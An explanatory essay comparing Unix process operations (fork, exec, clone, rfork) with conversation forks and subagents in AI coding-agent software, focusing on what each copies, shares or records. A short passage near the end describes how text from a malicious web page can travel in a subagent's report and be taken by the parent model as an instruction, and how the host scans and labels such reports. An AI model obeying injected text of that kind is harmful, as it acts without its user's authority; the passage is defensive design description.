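# Fork, exec, clone and threads as models for branching AI agent contexts

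## Processes, agent contexts and the records that connect them

Unix-family operating systems, such as Linux and macOS, have separate operations for starting and changing running work. Fork copies a running program. Exec replaces a running program with a different one. Threads are lines of execution that run side by side in the same memory, and Linux uses the clone call to implement both fork and thread creation. Software for AI agents (language models that act through tools such as a command line) now has similar-looking operations. A user can fork a conversation, an agent can start another agent, a summary can replace a long history, and a saved conversation can resume days later.

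Each of these operations links something earlier to something later, and the easiest way to record the link is a family tree, with an arrow from parent to child. The comparison with Unix should help decide whether one kind of arrow is enough or each operation needs its own. It requires some vocabulary from both Unix and AI agents.

### Processes

A process is a running program. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, defines a live process as an address space with one or more threads executing in it, plus the system resources those threads need (reproduced in Warsaw University of Technology's *POSIX excerpts*). The address space is the memory the process can refer to. An editor and a browser on one machine have separate address spaces, so a bug in the editor cannot overwrite the browser's data.

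The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process a number called its process identifier, or PID. The Open Group's standard (2024) guarantees that this number is unique only during the process's lifetime; afterwards the system can reuse it for a new process. A process reaches files, pipes and network connections through file descriptors, which are small integers that identify what it has opened. Each descriptor refers to a kernel record that holds, among other things, the current position in the file, and descriptors in different processes can refer to the same record. Every process also has a parent, normally the process that created it, and has the parent's PID as an attribute.

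Fork creates a new process, the child, by duplicating the process that calls it (Linux man-pages, *fork(2)*). Exec loads a new program into the calling process, replacing its existing program and memory (Linux man-pages, *EXECVE(2)*). A thread is one line of execution within a process. It has its own stack but shares global memory with the process's other threads (Linux man-pages, *pthreads(7)*).

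The parent process ID records little about these operations, so Unix provides a less complete lineage record than they suggest. Under the Open Group's definition, the ID refers to a process's creator only while the creator lives, and after that to some system process. According to Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, exec changes neither the PID nor the parent's PID, so the two numbers don't show whether a process has replaced its program. All the threads of a process also share both numbers. This is not a defect in an operating system, because one job of a parent is to collect its child's exit status, and for that the kernel needs only a current parent, not a history.

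### How an agent runs

A language model takes a sequence of text and produces a continuation. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program, the host program (OpenAI calls it the "harness"), runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The host assembles a list containing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on permissions and the working directory, and finally the user's message, for example a request to add an architecture diagram to a file. It sends the list to the model, which returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, such as a request to print the file's contents. If the model returns a tool call, the host runs the command, appends the call and its output to the list, and sends the whole list again. The loop stops when the model returns an answer. When the user replies, the next round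 starts from the full list with the reply at the end.

OpenAI's interface optionally lets a request refer to an earlier response instead of resending everything, but Codex does not use this option, so each of its requests is complete in itself. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) presents an experimental system that runs every agent as a Unix process. There too, a local host keeps the history, and the remote model keeps no state between calls.

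The host stores the conversation as a list of items, which it can copy or edit. Copying the list creates a second conversation, dropping the last five items restores an earlier one, and replacing the first hundred with a summary produces a shorter one. None of this requires anything of the model, which continues whatever list it receives. Bolin notes that Codex's lists include encrypted reasoning items, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The host can copy these items but can't read them.

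Five things in this arrangement are easy to confuse. The *model* is the trained network that produces the text. The *context* is the instructions, messages and tool results that the model receives in one call. A *session* is a stored conversation with its own identifier, and it can outlast the program that wrote it. An *agent instance* is one running loop that calls a model and carries out its tool requests. The *workspace* is the files and processes the agent acts on.

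An agent's context, session history, workspace and process do not always correspond in practice. After a host compacts a long history, the context holds only a condensed version of the session. In Codex, compaction replaces the history list with a smaller one that represents it. The workspace is also separate from the conversation. Anthropic, whose Claude models run in a similar kind of host, warns developers that "sessions persist the conversation, not the filesystem", and that file edits made in a forked session are visible to any other session working in the same directory. An agent instance corresponds to a process in Quine, where the PID is the agent's identifier, but this is not always the case. Ke points out that popular frameworks such as AutoGen and CrewAI typically keep many agents as objects inside a single process, so the PID cannot distinguish between them.

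A *subagent* is an agent instance that another agent instance starts, usually to hand over part of a task. A fresh subagent receives a task prompt but none of the conversation of the agent that started it. The name of an operation doesn't reliably show what it copies. Quine's tool for starting a subagent is called "fork", but Ke describes each child as starting with an independent context window, which a Unix programmer would not expect of a fork. According to one sentence in the paper, children do inherit the parent's "context history", but this contradicts the paper's own lifecycle diagram.

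A *checkpoint* is a saved state of a session or workspace that a later operation can restore. Anthropic stores file checkpoints separately from conversations, so a user can restore the files while the conversation still describes the edits.

Other terms have conflicting meanings. In Unix, a session is a group of processes that share a session identifier and usually a terminal. Codex calls a conversation a "thread", which has no particular connection to a POSIX thread. Here, *session* means the stored conversation and *thread* means the line of execution, except in names from Codex's interface.

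### Three operations, one arrow

In this example, an agent is working on a web shop. On Monday, agent instance A reads a configuration file that contains a database password, then, with the user's approval, deletes a directory of old logs. The user forks the conversation to try a different design, which creates instance B. A starts a fresh subagent, C, with the prompt "list every function that opens a database connection". The laptop restarts overnight, and on Tuesday the user resumes Monday's session, which creates instance D.

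The family tree has four nodes, with identical-looking arrows from A to each of B, C and D.

| Arrow | Conversation at the start | Session identifier | Who or what started it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | a copy of A's, up to the fork point | new | the user |
| A → C | a task prompt | new | A |
| A → D | A's own, continued | same as A's | the user |

An arrow of this sort is a generic parent–child edge, which records only that one instance created another. Strictly, A created only C. B exists because a user gave an order and a host program copied a list, and A need not have been running at the time. D is a new agent instance but not a new session, so if the nodes stood for sessions, the arrow from A to D would be a loop from A to itself. The three arrows share little more than that each points to an instance that came after A and derives from it in some way.

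None of these records shows how much of the conversation was passed on, or up to which point. They also omit whether the two contexts share a working directory and permissions, and who requested the later one. Some existing software already records more. The interface documented in OpenAI's *Codex App Server* gives a forked conversation a new identifier and a field naming the conversation it came from. A resumed conversation keeps its identifier, and subagent conversations have their own source categories. But the interface is meant for applications that display and continue conversations, and an investigator may need other distinctions.

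### When two arrows need telling apart

More detail is always possible, but two arrows need to be distinguished only when replacing one with the other would change the answer to a question someone has reason to ask. Three such questions come up often: who saw a piece of information, who performed an action, and under whose authority they performed it.

Suppose the database password turns up in a public bug report on Wednesday. Here, an agent instance "saw" the password if a context in its loop contained it. B saw it, because the fork copied Monday's history and the host resends that history with every call. D saw it too, unless compaction had removed it first. C did not receive it with its prompt. If the three arrows are identical, an investigator must either suspect all three descendants or open every transcript. Labelling the arrows correctly shortens the work, but C works in the same directory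 as A and may have opened the configuration file itself. Only a record of C's tool calls can show whether it did. Information also travels against the arrow, because a subagent returns a result to the agent that started it, so anything C puts in its answer ends up in A's context.

Suppose the old logs turn out to be important, and an investigator searches the stored sessions for the command that deleted them. The search finds the command in both the original session and B's, because the copied history includes A's tool calls. Only one deletion took place. To attribute it correctly, the investigator has to know that B is a fork and where it forked, because the actions recorded in B's session before that point are A's and only the later ones are B's. The resumed run has the opposite problem. Monday's and Tuesday's actions share one identifier, although two agent instances performed them, possibly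 using different models. Codex lets a client resume a conversation with a different model from the one on record, and issues a warning when that happens. The session identifier alone may therefore not be enough to determine which instance or model performed an action.

A parent arrow helps least in determining authority, and Unix offers a precedent for keeping permissions separate from parentage. Each Unix process has user identifiers that determine who owns it and what it may access. A forked child starts with copies of its parent's identifiers, but exec can change the effective ones. If the program file has the set-user-ID bit set, the process takes on the rights of the file's owner, while its parent stays the same.

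In agent software, descent does not determine permissions either. When a Codex client starts a conversation, it sets an approval policy and a sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can reach. The client can change both for a later turn, so Tuesday's run may have broader permissions than Monday's, even though both have the same identifier. B's history includes a copy of the user's "yes" to deleting the logs, but the host's rules, rather than the arrow or the copied text, determine whether that "yes" covers the next deletion B proposes.

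A host could find out who saw the password without recording lineage relations. Each request to the model is complete in itself, so the host could log every request and search the text. For exposure, this is the most reliable evidence, but the log is large. If each of *n* calls adds *k* tokens (the word fragments that models process) to a history that starts empty, the requests together contain *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. With 200 calls that each add 1,000 tokens, the finished history is 200,000 tokens long, while the log is about 20 million, a hundred times as much. The host could instead store only what each call added, but every entry would then have to name the earlier history it extends and say whether it does so as a copy, a continuation or a replacement. The host would therefore still be recording a lineage relation, with more information than "parent" alone.

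## What Unix copies, shares and replaces

A record that marks each entry as a copy, a continuation or a replacement needs precise definitions of those words. Unix needs them too, because a process has many separate pieces of state and one operation can treat them differently. Besides its memory, file descriptors and PID, a process has a working directory, an environment (named settings such as the user's home directory) and a table of signal handlers, the functions that run when the kernel notifies the process of an event. Fork, for example, copies the memory, shares the position in an open file and starts the processor-time counters at zero.

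### Fork

Fork takes no arguments. A parent process makes the call, and both the parent and its new child return from it at the same point in the program. The program can tell which process it is running in from the return value, which is the child's PID in the parent and 0 in the child, according to Linux man-pages. If the kernel can't create a child, for instance because the user already has too many processes, the caller gets -1.

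The child has its own PID. Its memory starts with the same contents as the parent's, but after the fork neither process's writes change the other's memory. Linux copies a part of this memory only when one of the processes writes to it, a technique called copy-on-write. The kernel manages memory in pages, typically of 4 KiB, and each process has a page table that maps its addresses to physical memory. Fork duplicates the table, so both processes at first use the same physical pages, which the kernel makes read-only. When either process tries to write to a page, the processor interrupts it, the kernel gives it a private copy of that page, and the write goes ahead. A process with 1 GiB of memory has 262,144 pages, and if parent and child change ten of them after the fork, the kernel copies 40 KiB plus the page table.

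Fork duplicates the parent's file descriptors, but each duplicate refers to the same kernel record of the open file as the original, so parent and child share one position in the file. In the following C program, the file `letters.txt` contains `abcdefghij`.

```c
int count = 1;
char buf[3];
int fd = open("letters.txt", O_RDONLY);

if (fork() == 0) {         /* child */
    count = 2;
    read(fd, buf, 3);      /* reads "abc" */
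    _exit(0);
}
wait(NULL);                /* parent: wait for the child to finish */
read(fd, buf, 1);          /* reads "d" */
printf("%d\n", count);     /* prints 1 */
```

The child changes `count` and moves the file position, but only the move affects the parent. The parent prints 1 because the child changed its own copy of `count`, and it reads "d" because the child had already moved their shared file position. If the child had opened `letters.txt` itself, the kernel would have created a second record with its own position, and the parent would have read "a".

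Sharing the position lets a shell run two commands in turn and collect the output of both in one file. The second command continues writing where the first stopped. With separate positions, it would start at the beginning of the file and overwrite the first command's output.

The child doesn't inherit the parent's timers, memory locks or pending signals. It inherits file locks that belong to the kernel's record of an open file, but not those that belong to the process. It has only one thread, a copy of the one that called fork, but its memory includes any changes that the parent's other threads had not finished making.

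### Exec, and the usual sequence

A process calls exec with the name of a program file and a list of arguments. The kernel starts the new program from the beginning, with the same PID and parent. A successful exec never returns, because the new program has replaced the code that called it.

The new program still inherits some state from the old one. Open descriptors stay open with their file positions unchanged, according to Linux man-pages' *exec(3p)*, unless the old program marked them "close-on-exec". The environment also carries over unless the caller supplies another one. Exec has to reset signal handlers because they are functions in the old program, but a signal that the old program ignored stays ignored. The `nohup` command relies on this. It ignores the signal that a closing terminal sends, then executes the user's command, which keeps running after the user logs out.

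Programs usually combine the two calls. Suppose a user types `sort names.txt > sorted.txt` into a shell:

1. The shell forks. The child is a second copy of the shell.
2. The child closes descriptor 1, its standard output, and opens `sorted.txt`. The kernel assigns the lowest free number, so the file becomes descriptor 1.
3. The child calls exec to run `sort`, which writes to descriptor 1 as usual and needs no code for redirecting output.
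4. The shell waits for the child to finish and collects its exit status. Its own descriptor 1 still refers to the terminal, because the child changed only its copy of the descriptor table.

The child prepares between `fork` and `exec`, while it still runs the shell's code. It can also change its working directory or give up permissions then, using the same system calls that any process uses on itself. Afterwards, a process listing shows `sort` as a child of the shell but doesn't show this preparation.

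### Clone

Fork's treatment of each piece of state is largely fixed, whereas Linux's clone lets the caller choose. CS50's *clone, __clone2, clone3*, a copy of the Linux manual page that Harvard's introductory computing course hosts, lists more than twenty flags. Six of them cover most of what distinguishes a process from a thread:

| Flag | With the flag | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| CLONE_VM | caller and child run in the same memory | the child gets a copy |
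| CLONE_FILES | both use one descriptor table, so a file that either opens or closes is open or closed for both | the child gets a copy of the table, with file positions still shared |
| CLONE_FS | both have one working directory and one root directory | the child gets copies |
| CLONE_SIGHAND | both use one table of signal handlers | the child gets a copy |
| CLONE_THREAD | the child joins the caller's thread group and shares its PID | the child starts a new group with a new PID |
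| CLONE_PARENT | the child's recorded parent is the caller's parent | the recorded parent is the caller |

In *Threads*, Linux creator Linus Torvalds (2004) describes the two ends of this range. Fork is a clone call that shares none of these resources and asks only for a signal to the parent when the child ends. A typical thread comes from a call with nearly all the sharing flags set. Combinations in between also work. For example, two processes can share a descriptor table but not memory, so that one opens files for the other. But each resource on the list is either wholly shared or wholly separate, so the caller can't share half of the memory.

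Some combinations of flags make no sense, and the kernel rejects them. CLONE_THREAD requires CLONE_SIGHAND, which requires CLONE_VM. A signal handler is a function at a particular memory address, so two processes can't usefully share a table of handlers unless the same functions are at those addresses in both. These two rules reduce the 64 possible combinations of the six flags to 32.

CLONE_PARENT makes a new process's recorded parent its creator's parent instead of its creator. Suppose a shell with PID 100 starts a program with PID 200, which then calls clone with CLONE_PARENT and gets a child with PID 300. Process 300's parent PID is 100, and the kernel notifies process 100 when process 300 ends. In the process tree, 200 and 300 are siblings, although 200 created 300. A new thread's recorded parent is also its creator's parent. The recorded parent is therefore the process that receives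 the exit notice, which is usually the creator but doesn't have to be.

Newer flags concern supervision. The kernel developer Christian Brauner has proposed one that ties the child's life to a pidfd, a file descriptor that always refers to the same process, whereas a PID can be reused. When the pidfd closes, the kernel kills the child. Corbet (2026), in *As ye clone(), so shall ye AUTOREAP*, reports that Torvalds objected because a program could then kill a more privileged one during a sensitive operation. Brauner's next version prevented such children from gaining privileges. The flag doesn't affect what the child copies or shares, only who can end it, which a parent field doesn't record.

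### Plan 9's rfork

Clone's flags mostly offer a choice between sharing and copying. Plan 9, an operating system that Bell Labs developed after Unix, added the option of starting empty. According to *fork, rfork*, the manual page for Plan 9's process-creation calls, three resources can be shared, copied or started empty: the environment, the descriptor table and the name space, which determines what files a process can see and under what names. For the environment, the flag RFENVG makes a copy and RFCENVG starts the child with an empty one. With neither flag, parent and child share it. A caller can't set both. Memory can only be shared or copied, and the stack always stays separate.

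Linux and Plan 9 also differ in what happens when the caller leaves a flag out. Without CLONE_FILES, a Linux child gets a copy of the descriptor table. Without the corresponding flag on Plan 9, parent and child share the table. Plan 9 defines even plain fork as a call to rfork with three flags. One creates a process, another copies the descriptor table, and the third gives the child its own group for a form of synchronisation. None of these flags affects the environment or the name space, so parent and child share both. If the child changes an environment variable, the parent sees the change. On Unix it wouldn't, because the environment is part of the memory that fork copies. What a child inherits from fork therefore depends on the operating system, even between Unix and Plan 9, which came from the same laboratory.

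RFPROC, the flag that creates a process, is optional. Without it, rfork applies the requested changes to the caller, so a process can use rfork to give itself an empty environment.

### The treatments side by side

The table compares the state of the new process, thread or program with the caller's. *Kept* applies only to exec, since the other operations create a new process or thread. *Fresh* in the last column means a new PID, with the caller recorded as the parent.

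| Operation | Memory | Descriptor table | File positions | Working directory | Environment | PID and parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fork | copied | copied | shared | copied | copied | fresh |
| exec | fresh | kept, except close-on-exec | kept | kept | kept, unless the caller supplies another | kept |
| thread creation | shared | shared | shared | shared | shared | shared |
| fork, then exec | fresh | copied, except close-on-exec | shared | copied | copied, unless the caller supplies another | fresh |

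The table leaves out a thread's own stack and thread ID.

The first and last rows look the same in the process tree, each with a new PID and an arrow from the caller, but they differ in memory. For example, if a user sets `secret=abc` in a shell and runs `(echo $secret)`, the shell typically forks a copy of itself, which prints `abc`. If the user runs `sh -c 'echo $secret'` instead, the shell forks a child that executes a new program, which prints an empty line. The new program would have received the variable only if the user had exported it to the environment.

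### Torvalds on "contexts of execution"

Clone can create either a process or a thread, depending on its flags. Torvalds defended this unified view of the two before the kernel had all of these flags. In August 1996, developers on the Linux mailing list were debating whether threads should share a PID. Eiserloh (1996), in *proc fs and shared pids*, took the conventional position that a thread runs within a process and is not itself a process.

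Torvalds (1996), in *proc fs and shared pids*, rejected the distinction between processes and threads. He argued that both are a "context of execution" (unrelated to an agent's context), meaning all the state of running code, such as processor registers, memory mappings, permissions, open files and signal handlers. These contexts can share any part of that state, and the traditional thread is one pattern of sharing. In his view, that pattern owed its importance to standards rather than good design.

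His argument relies on programs that are neither traditional processes nor traditional threads. One example is an external version of `cd`, the command that changes the working directory. Normally `cd` has to be part of the shell, because a child process that changes its own directory doesn't change its parent's. Torvalds's version clones the shell with CLONE_FS and then executes a separate program. Exec gives that program its own memory, but the working directory remains shared, so when the program changes it, the shell's directory changes too. Torvalds called the example silly, but someone who thought only in terms of processes and threads would probably not have come up with it. A day later, Torvalds (1996) clarified that sharing covers changes made after the clone call as well as the state at the time.

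In *Who changed /proc/&lt;pid&gt;/ in 2.6.0-test5-bk9?* (2003), he called sharing resources "inherently bad" unless there is a reason to share them. He thought threads had a reason to share memory, because switching between them then takes much less work.

Linux kept clone as the common mechanism but lost some of the simplicity Torvalds claimed for it. In his second message of 7 August 1996, *proc fs and shared pids*, he argued that exec should replace only the caller's memory and that exit should end only the caller. Linux 2.4 introduced thread groups to support the POSIX idea of several threads with one PID. According to CS50, when a thread in a group now calls exec, the kernel terminates the others and the whole group becomes the new program. A fatal signal also ends every thread in the group.

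The kernel ended up with something very like the traditional process because users and standards needed rules for matters such as whether a kill command stops one thread or all of them, and a list of shared resources doesn't specify that. Agent records involve the same trade-off between a few named kinds and one kind with attributes.

### The case against fork

In *A fork() in the road*, Baumann, Appavoo and colleagues (2019) make the strongest published criticism of fork. They call it a clever hack that has outlived its usefulness and want kernels to remove it.

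Their argument is partly historical. Unix took the idea of fork from Project Genie, an earlier time-sharing system. Genie's fork could share the parent's memory with the child or give the child different memory, but it couldn't copy the parent's memory. The first Unix machine, a PDP-7, lacked the hardware to keep several processes in memory safely, so Unix wrote the running process to disk whenever it switched to another. To fork, it wrote the process to disk and kept running the version still in memory as the child. This took 27 lines of assembly code. On this account, Unix copied the process because that was easiest to implement at the time, not because anyone had judged copying better than the alternatives.

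An accidental design can still be a good one, so most of the paper concerns how fork works today. Baumann and colleagues admit that fork once made programming simple, because the call took no arguments and the child inherited everything. They argue that this is no longer true. POSIX now lists 25 special cases in how the child gets its state, and libraries need code to cope with a fork at any moment. For example, if a program has put a line of text in an output buffer but not yet written it out, fork copies the buffer, and the line can appear twice.

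Threads cause worse trouble because fork copies only the thread that calls it. If another thread holds the memory allocator's lock at that moment, the child's copy of the lock is never released, and the child waits forever the first time it tries to allocate memory. When a multithreaded program forks, POSIX therefore guarantees the safety of only a short list of functions in the child before exec, and the ordinary allocator isn't on it.

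The security objection to fork is that a child inherits every open descriptor and every secret in memory unless the programmer removes them, rather than only what it needs. Exec clears the memory but not the descriptors. When a server forks many workers without exec, they all have the same memory layout, which undermines the common defence of placing each new program's code and data at unpredictable addresses.

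The paper compares the speed of fork plus exec with that of posix_spawn, a standard call that starts a new program in a new process in one step. On the researchers' machine, posix_spawn took about half a millisecond regardless of the parent's size. The time for fork and exec grew with the parent's memory, because copy-on-write still has to duplicate the page table and mark pages read-only. The paper also cites delays of up to 100 milliseconds in the Chrome browser. Fork may also require memory that the child never uses. Parent and child could each rewrite every page, so a kernel that guarantees enough memory for both would have to reserve twice as much. By default, Linux lets processes reserve more memory than it has and may kill a process if it runs out.

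Replies on the Linux news site LWN dealt mostly with performance. In the comments under *Microsoft Research* (2019), LWN's notice of the paper, a reader called ecree argued that fork is slow only for programs that are too big, and that such a program should keep its data in one process and start its helpers from a smaller one. Another reader, Cyberax, gave the counterexample of a Java server that holds tens of gigabytes in one process so that requests can share data easily. Having to split such a server, he wrote, confirmed the paper's claim that programmers must design around fork. A third reader suggested vfork, a variant in which the child borrows the parent's memory until it calls exec. Baumann and colleagues consider vfork too difficult to use safely in most cases. Even if ecree is right about program design, the argument doesn't solve the problems of inherited secrets and locks.

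In *Fork considered harmful*, a post to the Unix Heritage Society's mailing list, Chiappa (2019) observed that fork both creates a process and replicates an existing process's environment. He argued that small systems often combine such jobs but have to separate them as they grow. In reply, Cross (2019) disliked the paper's tone but thought its substance "largely on point". He described Akaros, a research operating system that creates a process in one step and lets it run in a second, so that the parent can set up the child's descriptors and environment in between. This keeps the convenience that fork followed by exec offers shells, without running a copy of the parent in the meantime.

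Baumann and colleagues propose something similar for advanced uses, alongside a better posix_spawn for ordinary ones. A new process would start with empty memory, and its creator would fill in what it needs. The programmer would still have to decide what the child should have, but if they forgot to supply something, the child would usually fail early enough for someone to notice. With fork, a programmer who forgets to remove a descriptor or a password leaves the child with access it shouldn't have, and nothing appears to go wrong.

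Clone doesn't satisfy the critics, because for almost every resource it only lets the caller share or copy. Linux has no general option to start a resource fresh, as rfork does for the environment. There are exceptions, such as a clone child's list of pending semaphore adjustments (bookkeeping for locks), which starts empty without the relevant flag. A flag added later, CLONE_CLEAR_SIGHAND, resets the child's signal handlers to their defaults.

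Some programs use fork because it copies memory. The Redis database forks to save a consistent snapshot to disk while the parent continues to serve requests, and Android starts applications by forking a process that has already loaded the common code. These programs can't use posix_spawn instead, because the child needs the parent's state. Baumann and colleagues accept this and suggest a separate call for copy-on-write snapshots. They also concede that future systems will have to support fork for a long time. They cite a count of 1,304 Ubuntu packages that call fork and 41 uses of posix_spawn.

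The argument resumed in 2026, this time because of coding agents, which repeatedly start short-lived tools like `git` and `sed` while they inspect and edit files. Li Chen, quoted by Guzik (2026) in *exec*, proposed "spawn templates" to let Linux start the same program repeatedly with less overhead, and named agent software as the main target. Guzik thought the whole fork-and-exec idiom "needs to be retired". Horn (2026), in *exec*, partly disagreed. He thought vfork followed by exec was a decent foundation for more convenient interfaces, but that applications shouldn't use it directly. Brauner (2026), in *exec*, preferred to let programs assemble a new process step by step through a pidfd, and his sketch starts from an empty process. According to LinuxBot's notice of *Moving beyond fork() + exec()*, an LWN article on the debate, the kernel developers won't accept Chen's proposal in its current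 form, but it may lead to a new way of creating processes.

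## Starting an agent from a copied conversation or from a fresh prompt

Critics of Unix fork want a new process to start empty and receive only what its creator supplies. In agent software, a user or an agent can start new work that way, from a task prompt alone, or as with fork, from a copy of an existing conversation. Some software also lets an agent start a subagent that has a copy of the conversation and returns a result when it finishes.

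### Copying a conversation

A conversation fork creates a new session that begins with a copy of another session's history and leaves the original unchanged. Anthropic gives an example for Claude's Agent SDK, a library for building programs around its Claude models:

1. A program asks the agent to analyse the code that logs users in. The SDK saves the conversation to disk, including every tool call and result, and returns the session's identifier with the answer.
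2. The program makes a second call with that identifier, the fork option and a new prompt, which asks about a different login standard.
3. The SDK creates a session with its own identifier, copies the history into it and adds the new prompt. The agent doesn't have to read the code again, because the copied history contains what it read.
4. The program can later resume either session. The original contains nothing about the alternative.

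In Codex, the equivalent request is `thread/fork`, which gives the copy a new thread ID. The copy keeps its source's session ID, which identifies the original thread in a family of forks. If a user forks thread 1 to make thread 2, and then forks thread 2 to make thread 3, thread 3 has thread 2 as its source and thread 1's ID as its session ID. In OpenAI's example, the client sends only the source thread's ID. It can change the model, working directory and sandbox when it starts the next turn.

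The Agent Client Protocol, a common interface between code editors and coding agents, has a proposed method called `session/fork`, which is meant for side tasks. For example, a user might want the agent to describe its changes for a reviewer. If the editor sends that request in the main conversation, the request and the answer stay in the context and can affect later replies. With a fork, the editor can send it in a copy of the conversation and then close the copy.

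Under this proposal, the caller sets the new session's working directory and its MCP servers, which are separate programs that supply tools to an agent. The agent may refuse a combination it doesn't support, such as a fork into a different directory. An early draft let the caller send only the session's identifier. The proposers changed this partly because Claude's software doesn't store which MCP servers a session used, so an agent asked to fork an inactive session wouldn't know which ones to connect to.

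Unix fork copies a process's descriptor table together with its memory, so if the child's code uses an open file at descriptor 5, the file is there. When the caller chooses the tools for a forked conversation, they may not match the copied history. For example, the history may include ten successful database queries made through a tool that the new session doesn't have. The model may then try to call the missing tool or rely on results that it can no longer check.

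Unlike a forked process, which starts running immediately, a forked conversation does nothing until someone sends it a prompt. Forking the conversation also doesn't copy the files, so the host has to branch them separately.

### Forking at an earlier position

Users often want to go back to a point before the agent made a mistake. Unix fork can't do this, because the kernel keeps only a process's current memory. A host can do it with a conversation by copying only the items up to that point. The first 40 items of a 100-item history are the conversation as it stood after item 40, unless the host has since replaced them with a summary.

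By default, `session/fork` copies the whole session. On 14 November 2026, the Agent Client Protocol's proposal gained a way to fork at an earlier position, using cursors that identify positions in the history. The agent sends its cursors to the client and marks the ones where it can fork. The client includes one of these in its request, and the agent creates a session from only the history before that position. Two days later, the design entered the protocol's schemas behind flags that mark it as unstable.

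This supports several features of chat software. To edit a message, the client forks just before it and sends the replacement in the new session. To get a different answer, it forks at the same cursor and sends the original text again. To try a different follow-up, it forks just after one of the agent's replies.

An earlier version of the proposal identified the fork position by a message ID. The proposers rejected this because a client can't tell from a message ID whether the agent can fork there, and because some positions don't correspond to a message.

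If a client sends a cursor where the agent can't fork, the agent must return an error instead of copying the whole session. This matters when someone forks to leave something out. In the web-shop example, a user might choose a position before the agent read the file with the database password. If the agent silently copied the full session instead, the new session would contain the password, and the user would have no reason to look for it there. Even a correct fork changes only the conversation. If the user forks from a point before the agent deleted the old logs, the new history doesn't mention the deletion, but the logs are still gone.

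The new session doesn't inherit the source's cursors, and the protocol doesn't require it to keep the source's message IDs. A client therefore can't rely on matching identifiers in the two histories to find the fork point. Whoever records the fork has to include both the source's name and the position in the source where the fork was made.

A Codex client could fork a whole thread and then drop the last few turns from the copy, using a separate request in OpenAI's interface. The model would receive much the same context as after a fork at the earlier turn, but the records would contain a fork of the full thread followed by a rollback.

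### Starting with only a prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts subagents through a tool named Agent, which the main agent calls with a task prompt. According to Anthropic, this prompt is the only content that the main agent passes to a fresh subagent, so it has to include any file paths, error messages and decisions that the task depends on. If the main agent has found that a test fails only with one version of the database, but writes just "fix the failing test", the subagent has to find the cause again and may fix the wrong thing.

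According to Anthropic, the host also gives the subagent a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation), the project's instruction files and, in a Git repository, a snapshot of the repository's current state. Claude Code's built-in agents for searching code and planning skip the instruction files and the snapshot to save time and money.

None of this added material comes from the parent's conversation, which complicates the search for the leaked password. In the web-shop example, subagent C didn't receive the password from A. If someone had written the password into the project's instruction file, A and C would probably both have seen it there. An arrow from A to C would then wrongly suggest that A had passed it to C.

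Tools, model and permissions each follow a separate rule:

- **Tools.** The subagent gets its parent's tools minus a short list, which includes the tool for asking the user a question. Subagents run in the background by default, and there the host removes more of the built-in tools. The subagent's definition, a file or setting that describes what it is for, can restrict them further.
- **Model.** The parent can name a model when it starts the subagent. Otherwise the host uses the one in the subagent's definition, then one from an environment variable, and finally the parent's own.
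- **Permissions.** The subagent inherits the main conversation's permission mode, which controls what it may do without asking the user. Its definition can specify another mode, but the host ignores that if the main conversation is in one of several more permissive modes.

Because of this last rule, a subagent that the developer has configured to ask for permission will still skip the prompts if the session skips them. Removing tools from the subagent is a more reliable way to restrict it.

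Permissions can also pass from child to parent. When a background subagent needs approval, Claude Code shows the request in the user's main session. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, it applies to both the subagent and the main conversation. On Unix, a child that gains rights doesn't pass them to its parent. Such a subagent starts with a fresh history, gets a reduced version of its parent's tools, and shares lasting grants with its parent. Plan 9's rfork also treats each resource separately, but its caller can see the choices in the flags.

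When a subagent finishes, only its final message goes back to the parent, and its searches and failed attempts stay in its own context. Reading that message is riskier than checking a Unix process's exit status, a number between 0 and 255, because the message enters the parent's context as text. The model may treat a sentence in it as an instruction, even if the subagent copied that sentence from a malicious web page.

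Claude Code therefore scans the report before the parent receives it and alters text that imitates the host's messages. It also adds a header saying that the report comes from the subagent and doesn't carry the user's authority. The scan doesn't assess whether the content is malicious, so the main protection remains the permission check on whatever the parent does next.

A fresh subagent most resembles a Unix process created by fork and then exec. Each has a new identity, none of its creator's working memory, some inherited settings and a parent waiting for the outcome. Unlike a program such as `sort`, which needs only a file name to start work, a subagent may need an explanation of everything the parent has learned.

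### Copying the conversation and reporting back

When that explanation would be too long, Claude Code can start a forked subagent, which has the parent's whole conversation and the same system prompt, tools and model. The user starts one with the command `/subtask` and a description of the task. In recent versions, Claude can also start one unprompted. The forked subagent works in the background, and only its final result goes back to the parent. For instance, after an hour of investigating a payment bug, a user could have a fork write test cases while the main agent continues the repair. Both would have the results of the investigation.

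Unix fork determines both the state a child process starts with and which process receives its exit status. Agent software can choose these separately. A conversation fork starts with the source's history but doesn't return a result to it. A fresh subagent starts with only its prompt and returns a result. A forked subagent starts with the history and also returns a result. If the user opens a new session, its agent has no history from the old one and reports only to the user.

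The recipient of a subagent's result can also change. In Claude Code, subagents can start subagents of their own. When a program rather than a person at a terminal runs the session, a nested subagent may still be working in the background after the subagent that started it has finished. It then reports to the main conversation instead. Unix similarly gives a new parent to a process whose parent has died. A record that names only the subagent's creator won't show which context received the result.

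The table compares the operations as Anthropic's software implements them.

| | Conversation fork | Fresh subagent | Forked subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | copied | none; starts with a task prompt | copied |
| System prompt | from the new call's options | its own | same as the parent's |
| Tools | from the new call's options | the parent's, minus some | same as the parent's |
| Permissions | from the new call's options | the main conversation's mode, which a definition can sometimes change | the main conversation's mode |
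| Files | shared with sessions in the same directory | shared with the parent, unless it has a separate copy of the repository | shared with the parent, unless it has a separate copy of the repository |
| Results | stay in the new session | final message goes to the parent | final message goes to the parent |

A copied agent also needs a way to tell that it is the copy. A forked process can check the return value of fork, but a model has only the text it receives, so the host has to include the difference in that text. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* shows how Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, does this. A model starts a fork with a tool call, so the copied history can end with a call that has no result yet. The host adds a placeholder result and a message with the child's task.

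Qwen Code doesn't let forks create further forks. The host searches the conversation for a tag that marks a fork, and refuses the request if it finds one. This check would stop working if a later summary of the history dropped the tag. Unix avoids this problem because the kernel keeps each process's PID outside the process's own memory.

In Qwen Code, the parent immediately gets its own placeholder result and keeps working. When the fork finishes, the host updates the user's display, but the design describes no later message to the parent. So forked subagents that copy the full conversation can still differ in whether the parent receives the outcome.

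### Reusing computation for a shared beginning

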